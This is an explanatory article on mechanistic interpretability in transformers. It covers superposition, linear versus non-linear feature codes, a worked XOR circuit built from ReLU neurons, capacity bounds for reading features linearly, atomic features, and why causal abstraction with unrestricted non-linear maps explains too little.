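# Explaining non-linear neuron computations in transformers as multi-step circuits over linear features

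## Neurons, linear features and circuits, and what it means to convert one into another

A transformer is the neural network behind today's language models. It turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Training sets the numerical weights inside the layers, and nobody decides beforehand what each weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the weights do after training, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

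Neurons, the small units that add up their inputs and then apply a non-linear function, have been the hardest part of transformers to understand. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) left neurons out of most of their analysis and considered this a major weakness. Part of the difficulty is that the same neuron can be described in two very different ways. Suppose it helps a network recognise something that no simple reading of its inputs would reveal. One description is that the inputs already contained the answer in a non-linear code, which the neuron deciphers. The other is that the inputs contained only simple ingredients, and the neuron carried out one step in working out the answer. Many interpretability researchers try to turn descriptions of the first kind into descriptions of the second. Whether this improves understanding or only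 changes the wording is less obvious than it sounds, and judging it requires some vocabulary.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding, a vector the network learned for that token, and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. Attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which consist of neurons and work on each position separately.

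Written out, with x for the residual stream vector, an MLP layer does this:

h = ReLU(W_in · x + c)

x_new = x + W_out · h

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron has one row of W_in, one entry of c and one column of W_out. It uses its row to compute a weighted sum of x, adds its entry of c, and applies ReLU to the result. The layer then multiplies the neuron's column by this output and adds the product to the stream. Many language models use a smoother function called GeLU instead of ReLU, and they rescale x before each layer uses it. The arithmetic below omits both GeLU and the rescaling.

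Without the non-linear function, a stack of such layers would reduce to one weighted sum. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) illustrates the limit of weighted sums with the rule that an income of 1500 is low except for people under 30. Neurons can express this exception, but a weighted sum cannot because it gives income the same weight at every age.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them add their outputs to the same vector.

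### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Some neurons respond to a single property of the input, called a feature, while others respond to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes both kinds in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some neurons respond to curves at one particular angle and to little else. Another neuron, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, even though cats and cars share no subtle property that would explain this. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make weights very hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections.

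Another case from InceptionV1 suggests where polysemantic neurons come from. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron. The network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

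Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

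Superposition makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring arms of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes this false reading. But if both neighbours of a feature are active at once, their false readings add up to 0.62 and 0.31 remains after the subtraction, so superposition works when features are rarely active.

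Under superposition, each feature still has its own direction, but that direction doesn't line up with any single neuron. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not evidence that the model encodes features in some unusual way.

### What makes a representation linear

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues called a representation linear if each feature corresponds to a direction. The activation vector (the numbers at one point in the network) is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The features can be complicated, highly non-linear functions of the input text, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

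Two years later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), co-author Chris Olah wrote that this definition had combined two different claims. In Olah's view, the important claim is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, which requires two properties. The first is *composition as addition*, which means that when several features are present, their vectors add. The second is *intensity as scaling*, which means that when a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction. The other claim is that every feature is one-dimensional, which can be false even when both properties hold. For instance, the days of the week might lie on a circle within a plane. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, and addition and scaling work as before along that ray. Olah expected that most interpretability work would need little change if multidimensional features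 were discovered. A failure of addition or scaling would be far worse, because researchers would have to reconsider how to think about weights at all.

A non-linear code is a way of storing a feature that breaks these properties, so that no single direction reveals it. An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* has a clean example, which packs two numbers p and q, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

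t = (⌊Z·p⌋ + q) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down, and Z is a whole number. If Z = 3, p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, then Z·p is 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so t = 1.6/3 ≈ 0.53. Multiplying t by 3 recovers 1.6. The whole part, 1, means that p lies in the middle third of its range, and the remainder, 0.6, is q. The value of t does not scale with p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves t unchanged, but raising it to 0.7 makes t jump to about 0.87.

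Elhage, Hume and colleagues did not think that even a code like this would be a fundamental obstacle. They wrote that one could treat the directions involved as linear features and reverse-engineer the packing and unpacking like any other circuit (in the sense *Zoom In* introduced, a set of features and the weighted connections between them). The exception would be a network that did complicated computation on the code without unpacking it, which they suspected was unlikely.

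### Probes and interventions

To find out what information a vector of activations holds, researchers can train a probe, a separate model that reads a feature from the vector. They run the network on many inputs whose correct labels they know, record the activations, and fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations. A linear probe uses only one weighted sum and a threshold. A non-linear probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer, so it can compute intermediate values before classifying the input.

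A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that this type of probe can read. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes between whether a weighted sum can separate two classes and whether one consistent direction turns one class into the other. The first does not guarantee the second. *Beyond Decodability* reports that vision models trained from scratch often allow good linear decoding even though their representations may not be sums of parts. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines a feature as weakly linear if a hyperplane separates the positive from the negative examples, and as linear in a stronger sense if a weighted sum recovers its value with a small error on every input. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that "linear representation" refers to several distinct claims,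 about decoding, intervention and superposition.

An intervention tests whether the network *uses* what the probe found. The researcher changes an activation, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They might add a feature's direction, set a neuron's output to zero, or paste in the activation from a different input. Editing the weights serves the same purpose. Probes and interventions both featured in the debate over Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on Othello moves, whose representation of the board at first seemed to need a non-linear probe.

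### One conversion, worked through

For sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain", let a be 1 if the city is in the country named and 0 otherwise. Let b be 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The sentence is true when exactly one of a and b is 1. This function is called exclusive or (XOR).

Suppose the network stores a and b as linear features, a along the unit vector u and b along the unit vector v, with u and v at right angles. If we ignore everything else in the stream, x = a·u + b·v.

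No single weighted sum can read XOR from this vector. Such a sum has the form p·a + q·b + k, where p and q are weights and k is a constant, and it would have to be positive when XOR is true and negative when it is false. The two true cases require p + k > 0 and q + k > 0, which add up to p + q + 2k > 0. The two false cases require k < 0 and p + q + k < 0, which add up to p + q + 2k < 0. No numbers satisfy both, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by computing "a or b".

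Now add one neuron with input weights u + v and the constant −1. It computes ReLU(a + b − 1).

| a | b | a + b − 1 | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is active only when a and b are both 1, so it computes AND. The layer writes the result along a new direction n, at right angles to u and v, and the stream becomes a·u + b·v + AND·n. Any later-layer neuron with input weights u + v − 2n now receives exactly a XOR b.

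One neuron is enough to compute the XOR of a and b only because the residual stream carries a and b past it. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) proves that a single ReLU unit cannot output XOR by itself. The standard textbook network, given in the notes *Deep Feedforward Networks*, has two hidden neurons, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), with output weights 1 and −2. Since a + b is never negative, ReLU(a + b) just copies its input, which the residual stream already does in a transformer. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) explains the textbook network geometrically. The input weights merge the two true cases into one point, on a straight line between the two false ones. The ReLU then bends the line so that a flat boundary can separate the middle point from the other two.

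The same network can also be described in terms of a non-linear code. Before the neuron, XOR equals 1 − |a + b − 1|, which is 1 when the activation lies on a certain centre line and 0 when it lies a fixed distance to either side. A non-linear probe could read this value without error. The residual stream encodes XOR as closeness to the centre line, and the MLP layer converts it into a form that later layers can read.

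XOR can be written as a two-step circuit over linear features. The residual stream holds two features, a and b. One neuron takes both as input and computes AND. A later neuron adds a, b and the AND output with weights 1, 1 and −2, which gives XOR. On this account, the network computes XOR through these steps, and the residual stream does not hold it beforehand.

Every number is the same in both descriptions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had noticed the general problem that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. The problem remains after the neuron. AND equals (a + b − XOR)/2, so the vector a·u + b·v + AND·n is also a·(u + n/2) + b·(v + n/2) − XOR·n/2. The same activations are therefore a sum of directions for a, b and AND, and also a sum of directions for a, b and XOR. One has to look at when the neuron is active to tell which of the two it computed,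 and at what the later layers read to tell which one matters.

Language models raise the same difficulty. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, participants try to explain why linear probes can read XORs that look useless, such as the XOR of "contains the word *true*" and "contains the word *banana*". One suggestion is that these XORs arise by accident. If the network writes feature a slightly differently whenever b is present, the stream contains a small extra term that appears only when both are active, and this acts as the AND·n term. If its length is 0.05, a probe can still recover XOR, but it has to multiply that component by 40 instead of the earlier 2, which also multiplies any noise there by 40. Another participant thought that some of these XORs could be useful, particularly those involving "not". The two explanations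 can both be right, for different XORs.

### By what test is the circuit the better description?

The two descriptions predict the same outputs on the four ordinary cases, so unusual inputs are more useful for telling them apart. If a and b are both 0.5, the neuron receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and outputs 0, so the later reader gets 1. A network that computes XOR with two other neurons, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), agrees on all four ordinary cases but gives 0 on this input. Knowing only that the stream holds XOR in a non-linear code isn't enough to predict which answer a network will give. That also requires specifying the decoder, and if the decoder is the network's own neuron, specifying it means writing down the circuit.

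Interventions show the same difference. Silencing the AND neuron leaves the later component with a + b, which is wrong only when a and b are both 1, where it gives 2 instead of 0. Silencing ReLU(a − b) in the rival network makes the output wrong when a = 1 and b = 0. The circuits predict these failures. The code description does imply that no fixed vector added before the neuron will switch XOR on for every input. For example, adding u turns XOR on when a and b are both 0, but off when only b is 1.

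*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) makes the case for *brevity*. A programmer can understand a program without trying every input, because the code compactly describes its behaviour on a vast number of inputs. In Olah's analogy, activations are the program's variables and weights are its instructions, so we need to split the activations into parts we can understand separately. The argument doesn't apply to two yes/no features, because a four-row table is about as short as the circuit. With 100 such features, a full table would need 2^100 rows, while a circuit grows only with the number of features and connections in it.

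Describing the neuron as computing AND also accounts for its *use in later steps*. Once AND is in the stream, a later neuron can read XOR, "a or b" (which is a + b − AND), or any other yes/no function of the two. Describing the neuron only as "decodes XOR" would miss these other uses. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found this flexibility in trained networks, where changing the output weights lets the same neurons compute any other function of two inputs instead of AND. The example here is simpler than those networks, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

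The code description is still correct about what information the stream contains, and it requires fewer assumptions. The circuit description assumes that a and b are the right features to use. They were given in the worked example, but in a real model a researcher has to find them, and one who starts by looking for XOR may well find the non-linear pattern first.

These tests also don't identify a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 different subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each subset had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also used interventions to test whether the network implemented two candidate algorithms. Both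 passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching the algorithms' variables to neurons. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

This counts against any claim to have found *the* circuit. It gives much less support to the exotic code, since the rival readings are themselves step-by-step circuits. The method also probably overcounts the readings, because it treats each neuron as a logic gate and accepts any reading that keeps the gate's 0s and 1s apart. It therefore ignores the exact values that separated the two XOR networks above. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They also found fewer readings when they trained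 one network on several logic gates at once, up to about four. A language model uses each neuron for far more tasks, which may reduce the number of readings, but nobody can run the exhaustive count on a network of that size.

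## Why a network might store features as directions

The XOR circuit depended on the residual stream already holding a and b along two directions. If real networks stored simple features in some other form, a circuit over linear features would have no inputs to work with. Researchers have given several reasons to expect networks to store features as directions. Some concern how neurons read the residual stream, and others concern how layers write to it. These two kinds of reasons are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

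### Reading a feature in one step

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that storing features as directions makes them easy for the next layer to access. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's components. If a feature has strength f along a direction u, and the neuron's input weights are w, the feature adds f·(w·u) to that sum, whatever other features are present. The feature therefore pushes the neuron consistently up or consistently down. The next layer could not use a non-linearly stored feature this way in a single step.

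A single neuron can't reliably detect a high q from the packed number t = (⌊Z·p⌋ + q)/Z. With Z = 3, a high q of 0.6 makes t equal to 0.20, 0.53 or 0.87, depending on which third of its range p is in. A low q of 0.1 can make t equal to 0.37. A neuron that reads t has one weight and one threshold, so it can activate only above some value of t or only below it. It can't activate at both 0.20 and 0.87 while staying inactive at 0.37. One layer therefore has to extract q from t before the next layer can use it.

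Unpacking also requires neurons. ReLU neurons cannot produce the sudden jumps in this code, but they can approximate them with steep ramps. Elhage and colleagues estimated that this takes 12 neurons for each of the Z steps, and that the scheme only starts to beat linear storage at 36 neurons for packing and unpacking together. It might still be worthwhile if the network has to carry the information through many layers in little space. They acknowledged that the comparison was somewhat artificial because it used a single dimension and features that are always active, conditions in which superposition helps little. They suspected that superposition wins in large models, but called this an intuition.

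They gave two further reasons. A neuron that matches a template responds more strongly to a closer match, so a simple layer naturally produces graded strengths along a direction. And what a later layer learns about a direction from some inputs may carry over to very different inputs.

In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) argues that directions tolerate small errors better than a list of index numbers for the active features. A network could in principle store such a list in very little space, but a small error in an index number would identify a different feature altogether, whereas a small error in a sum of directions makes each reading slightly wrong. Vompa doesn't rule out such a list, but it is also hard to learn by gradient descent, the usual training method, which improves a network through many small changes to its weights.

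The access argument applies only to features that some later neuron has to read on its own. In the worked example, the stream held XOR non-linearly before the AND neuron, which was fine because no neuron needed to read XOR yet. A network with spare layers could also use them occasionally to decode a feature stored non-linearly. The pressure to store features as directions should be greatest for those that many later neurons use.

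### Writing by addition

One reason a network might store features as directions is that layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Two layers can therefore write features along different directions without either output having to depend on the other.

This works badly with a packed code. Suppose t holds p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, so that t ≈ 0.53, and a later layer adds 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 to t in order to increase q by 0.5. Then t becomes 0.70, which unpacks to a q of only 0.1 and a p in the top third of its range. The excess has carried over from q into p, as it does between digits in addition. If q had its own direction, adding 0.5 to it would only have made q's vector longer.

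*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note by the computer scientist John Hewitt, disputes how much the architecture guarantees here. Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear *with respect to*. The stream at any layer is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, each with weight 1. This tells us very little by itself, because we can also describe a network without residual connections as a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on all the others.

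Researchers usually want to know how adding a vector v at one layer changes the stream at later layers. The change is not just v, or even a simple function of v, because every later layer recomputes its output from the changed stream, and both its neurons and its normalisation (the rescaling step) respond non-linearly. For example, suppose u and v are unit vectors at right angles, the stream is 3u, and a layer rescales its input to length 1. The reading along u is then 1. Adding 4v gives a vector of length 5, so the reading along u after rescaling falls to 0.6, even though the component along u was still 3 before rescaling.

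Hewitt also rejects the idea that an MLP layer is a "linear reader". The layer does start with a weighted sum, but starting with a linear step doesn't make the whole function linear. Hewitt's objection to the idea that the layer writes linearly depends on the network's design. Hewitt's formula applies a normalisation step after the neurons produce their outputs, but a layer that rescales only its input writes exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' output columns. Hewitt would find even this only mildly interesting, because the weights still depend non-linearly on the input.

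Hewitt explicitly leaves aside the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. That hypothesis, like Olah's definition of linearity, concerns how features combine at one point in the network, so it can hold at every layer even if the steps between layers are highly non-linear. In the XOR circuit, for example, the AND neuron is non-linear, but the features before and after it lie along directions.

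Vompa partly answers the objection about normalisation by pointing out that rescaling shrinks a feature and the interference from other features by the same factor. In the example above, the readings along u and v fall from 3 and 4 to 0.6 and 0.8, so their ratio stays the same. A neuron that compares the two features would still work, but one with a fixed threshold might not.

Hewitt's main point still holds despite these replies. The architecture adds vectors, but that doesn't guarantee that their meanings add too. Hewitt does think that residual connections very likely make it easier for training to find functions that use this addition. That would push networks towards storing features as directions, but only experiments on trained networks can show how strongly.

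### Storing a feature and reading it are separate requirements

The addition argument is about how the network stores features, and the access argument is about how it reads them. Elhage and colleagues treated the two as going together, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers them separately.

In their notation, an activation vector has d dimensions and there are m possible features, at most k of which are active on any input. The list z gives each feature i a strength z_i between −1 and 1. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is the sum of z_i·a_i over all features, where a_i is the direction that stores feature i. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with the activation vector differs from z_i by less than ε.

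The direction that stores a feature and the probe that reads it need not be the same vector. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, suppose "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy". The probe (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Neither probe picks up the other feature, because each is perpendicular to the *other* feature's storage direction.

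With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, and the two requirements are no longer equivalent. Older results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough if any method of reading is allowed. The decoder searches through all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed vector and picks the one with the smallest total, which no weighted sum can do.

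Garg and colleagues prove that if every feature has to be read as a weighted sum, a number of dimensions proportional to k²·log m is enough, and a number proportional to at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number of dimensions needed rises roughly with the square of k, the number of features active at once, instead of with k.

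The k² factor comes from the worst case, in which the overlaps between a probe and the k active features all have the same sign and add up. To keep the total error below ε in that case, each overlap has to be below ε/k. Typical overlaps between random directions shrink as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

Choosing better directions can't remove most of this requirement on d. If d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some probe picks up interference of that size from at least 2k other features. For at least k of these, the interference has the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces an error larger than ε.

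A neuron's constant and non-linear function give it no real advantage over a plain weighted sum in reading features. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to yes/no features where the readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. An increasing function such as ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, so it cannot separate two cases that the weighted sum put in the wrong order. This qualifies the access argument, because a neuron can read a feature stored along a direction in one step only if the directions are not too crowded.

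### What the bounds mean in numbers

An allowed error of ε = 0.5 is just small enough to tell whether a yes/no feature is present. For that error and m = 1 million possible features, the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof imply that slightly more than 4k²·ln(m)/ε² dimensions are enough to read every feature correctly on *every* input.

Vompa only requires the readings to be right with probability 1 − δ for any particular set of active features when the directions are drawn at random. Without noise, 2k·ln(2m/δ)/ε² dimensions are then enough, which grows in proportion to k rather than k². The table uses δ = 1% and rounds to three figures.

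| Active features (k) | Enough for every input | Enough for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,530 | 765 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 |

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions would meet every requirement in the right-hand column and none in the left-hand one. The columns differ so much because the overlaps of ten active features mostly cancel and rarely all add up in the same direction. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a closely related estimate of the failure rate became accurate as failures became rare.

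The table's figures are for random directions, which trained networks don't use. Related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can end up close together. This helps when they occur together, as they usually do, but it could cause misreadings for an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". The table does resolve one worry, that linear storage would run out of room.

Because of the gap between linear and non-linear reading, a network could also store features along directions but pack them so densely that only a non-linear decoder can read them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition, meaning that no linear decoder can recover a feature accurately enough. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run suitable decoding algorithms, which estimate the active features, compare the estimate with the actual vector and correct it over several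 rounds. The proof does not show whether trained models do this. If they did, the decoder would still be a multi-step circuit over linear features, but it would have more steps, and a single linear probe would miss the features it reads.

### Some features, or all of them

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that "networks represent features as directions" could mean two things. The strong hypothesis is that *all* the features a network uses are linear directions, while the weak one is that *some* of them are. The arguments so far don't come close to establishing the strong hypothesis. They explain why directions are convenient, but other factors may lead a network to represent some features differently.

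In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use Smith's distinction to sort the evidence. They list 11 papers that report linear features, such as those for sentiment, the location of places and political perspective. Another six report counterexamples, including circular arrangements of weekdays in transformers and concentric codes in recurrent networks, an older type of language model. Lee and colleagues take these counterexamples as evidence that the strong hypothesis is false. The circles are less clear counterexamples than the concentric codes, because a feature can occupy a plane and still be linear under Olah's definition.

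A few good examples are enough to make the weak hypothesis true, and no counterexample can refute it, because it claims only that some features are linear. More than 35 papers in the survey assume linear representation to justify a method. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers who claim linear representation should name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, and set an acceptable error in advance. They should also specify whether they mean that a linear probe can read the feature or that the network uses it.

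The survey also compares theory with experiment, and the two agree rather poorly. The formal results concern the last layer, where a model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final vector x by that token's vector g. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is then exactly x·(g_queen − g_king), so a direction for this contrast exists by construction. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering (adding a vector to change the model's behaviour) worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The access argument doesn't obviously explain it, since the last layer is also read linearly.

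Training data also matters. Lee and colleagues describe tests by Jack Merullo and others of whether a linear map can turn a model's vector for a subject into its vector for a related object. This worked for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. These experiments test relations rather than single features, so they are only indirect evidence about how networks store features. Still, the frequency of the pairs made a difference even though the architecture was the same, which suggests that architecture alone does not explain linear structure.

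### Atomic features

In the XOR example, the same activations could be split into feature directions in two ways. If directions can be chosen this freely, it isn't clear in what sense a network has particular features. The newest formal version of the hypothesis concerns this problem.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate that there are M directions and that every activation vector is a sum of at most K of them with non-negative strengths. They also assume that different combinations of up to K features never produce the same vector. They prove that this description is unique under one further condition. No other set of directions can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features per input, and a smaller set is possible only if it sometimes needs at least twice as many active features. They call the features in this description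 atomic.

The theorem also requires inputs varied enough to cover every combination of K features at many different strengths. The XOR example fails this condition because a and b completely determine AND, so the theorem doesn't settle that case. This condition also limits the theorem's use for circuits in general, where many features are functions of earlier ones.

The theorem also doesn't prove that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues note that one might even use it to argue against the hypothesis. The usual tool for finding linear features is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Two autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different features, which seems odd if there is only one correct set.

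They answer that an autoencoder with too few features should still recover the most common atoms, and that a larger one should recover more. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The overlap was at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

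The theory also predicts that broad features that seem to break up in medium-sized dictionaries will come back in larger ones. A feature for words beginning with "a" did this. However, it no longer seemed to break up when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per input as the largest, so the earlier break-up may have been mostly a side effect of limiting them to fewer.

The stability is good evidence that the autoencoders are finding something real in the vectors, but weaker evidence that the vectors contain only directions, because a sparse autoencoder can only return directions. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on residual streams. Their postulate is also about how features are stored. It requires only that some function, possibly a non-linear one, can recover the features, which leaves open whether a single neuron could read them.

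These arguments give good reason to expect a network to store features as directions, especially features that many later neurons use, and the capacity results show that it has room to do so. They don't prove that it does. When a neuron seems to decipher a non-linear code, it makes sense to look first for linear features that the neuron might be combining. Only experiments on the particular network can show whether those features are there.

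## Why an unrestricted non-linear decoder explains too little

If a researcher finds no linear features that explain a neuron, they could train a powerful non-linear decoder on the activations. Even if it recovers the answer perfectly, this doesn't establish that the network stores the answer in a non-linear code, because the decoder may have computed the answer itself. The same doubt arose about the first Othello-GPT probes. Interventions test what the network does with the information, but the problem remains if they rely on an equally powerful decoder.

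### Causal abstraction and the swap test

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and proposes which part of the network's activations holds each variable. They then take a variable's value from one input, paste it into the computation for another input in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two still agree.

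*Parasite Features* by Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) uses addition as an example. To compute 27 + 64, the algorithm adds the ones digits to get 11, sets a "carry" variable to 1, and adds the carry to 2 + 6, which gives 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If that 0 replaces the carry in the first problem, the algorithm outputs 81. If the network implements this algorithm, it should also output 81 for 27 + 64 when the researcher replaces the part of its activations that holds the carry with the same part from 18 + 11.

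A variable such as the carry is rarely stored in a single neuron, so the map φ rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. Let h be the activation vector for 27 + 64 and h′ the one for 18 + 11. The researcher computes φ(h) and φ(h′), copies the carry's coordinates from φ(h′) into φ(h), applies the inverse of φ to the result, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

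The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to maximize this score while keeping the network's weights fixed. In its standard form, φ is a rotation, so each variable occupies one or more directions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this form and takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. In the XOR example, the residual stream holds only a and b before the AND neuron. Suppose φ leaves b unchanged and replaces a with 1 − a whenever b is 1. The first coordinate of φ then equals a XOR b on the four ordinary inputs.

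For an input with a = 1 and b = 1, XOR is 0. If we replace its first coordinate with the one from an input with a = 1 and b = 0, where XOR is 1, the new coordinates are (1, 1). The inverse of φ maps these to a = 0 and b = 1, so the network outputs 1, as it should if XOR were a stored variable. All the other swaps work too, so the score is 100%. The stream does determine XOR, but the step that computes XOR is inside φ.

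### Any algorithm, almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
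- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each input has its own activation vector, φ can use the vector to identify the input and look up the values that the algorithm's variables take on it. After a swap, the inverse of φ has to return an activation vector. The third assumption guarantees that there is one for which the network outputs whatever the algorithm predicts, so the inverse can return that one. In effect, φ is a huge lookup table that already contains the answers to the test. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

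The assumptions are fairly mild. The second has been proved to hold almost surely for transformers at initialisation, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the last layer of a language model may be unable to make certain tokens the top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

The theorem applies both to a ten-step circuit over linear features and to an algorithm that reads a strange code in one step, so a perfect score under an unrestricted map is not evidence for either.

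### Matching an algorithm to an untrained model

Training might not find a suitable map even if one exists, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. The first used a small three-layer network that receives four items and decides whether "the first two match" has the same truth value as "the last two match". With linear maps, the scores for algorithms that compute one or both of these comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, which could suggest that the network has finished with the comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, this drop disappeared and the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80%.

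Training didn't find a map for every algorithm. One that simply keeps a copy of the first item scored about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the non-linear map was too small for this variable.

The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses that order to pick the answer. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on openly available Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size on 100% of swaps.

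This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has no procedure for picking out the indirect object, so the map must have learned one during its own training. The random model only had to preserve enough information about the prompt and respond predictably to changes in its activations.

They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training, where it begins to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. We can therefore learn something about the model from the simplest map that works, but almost nothing from the score of the most powerful one.

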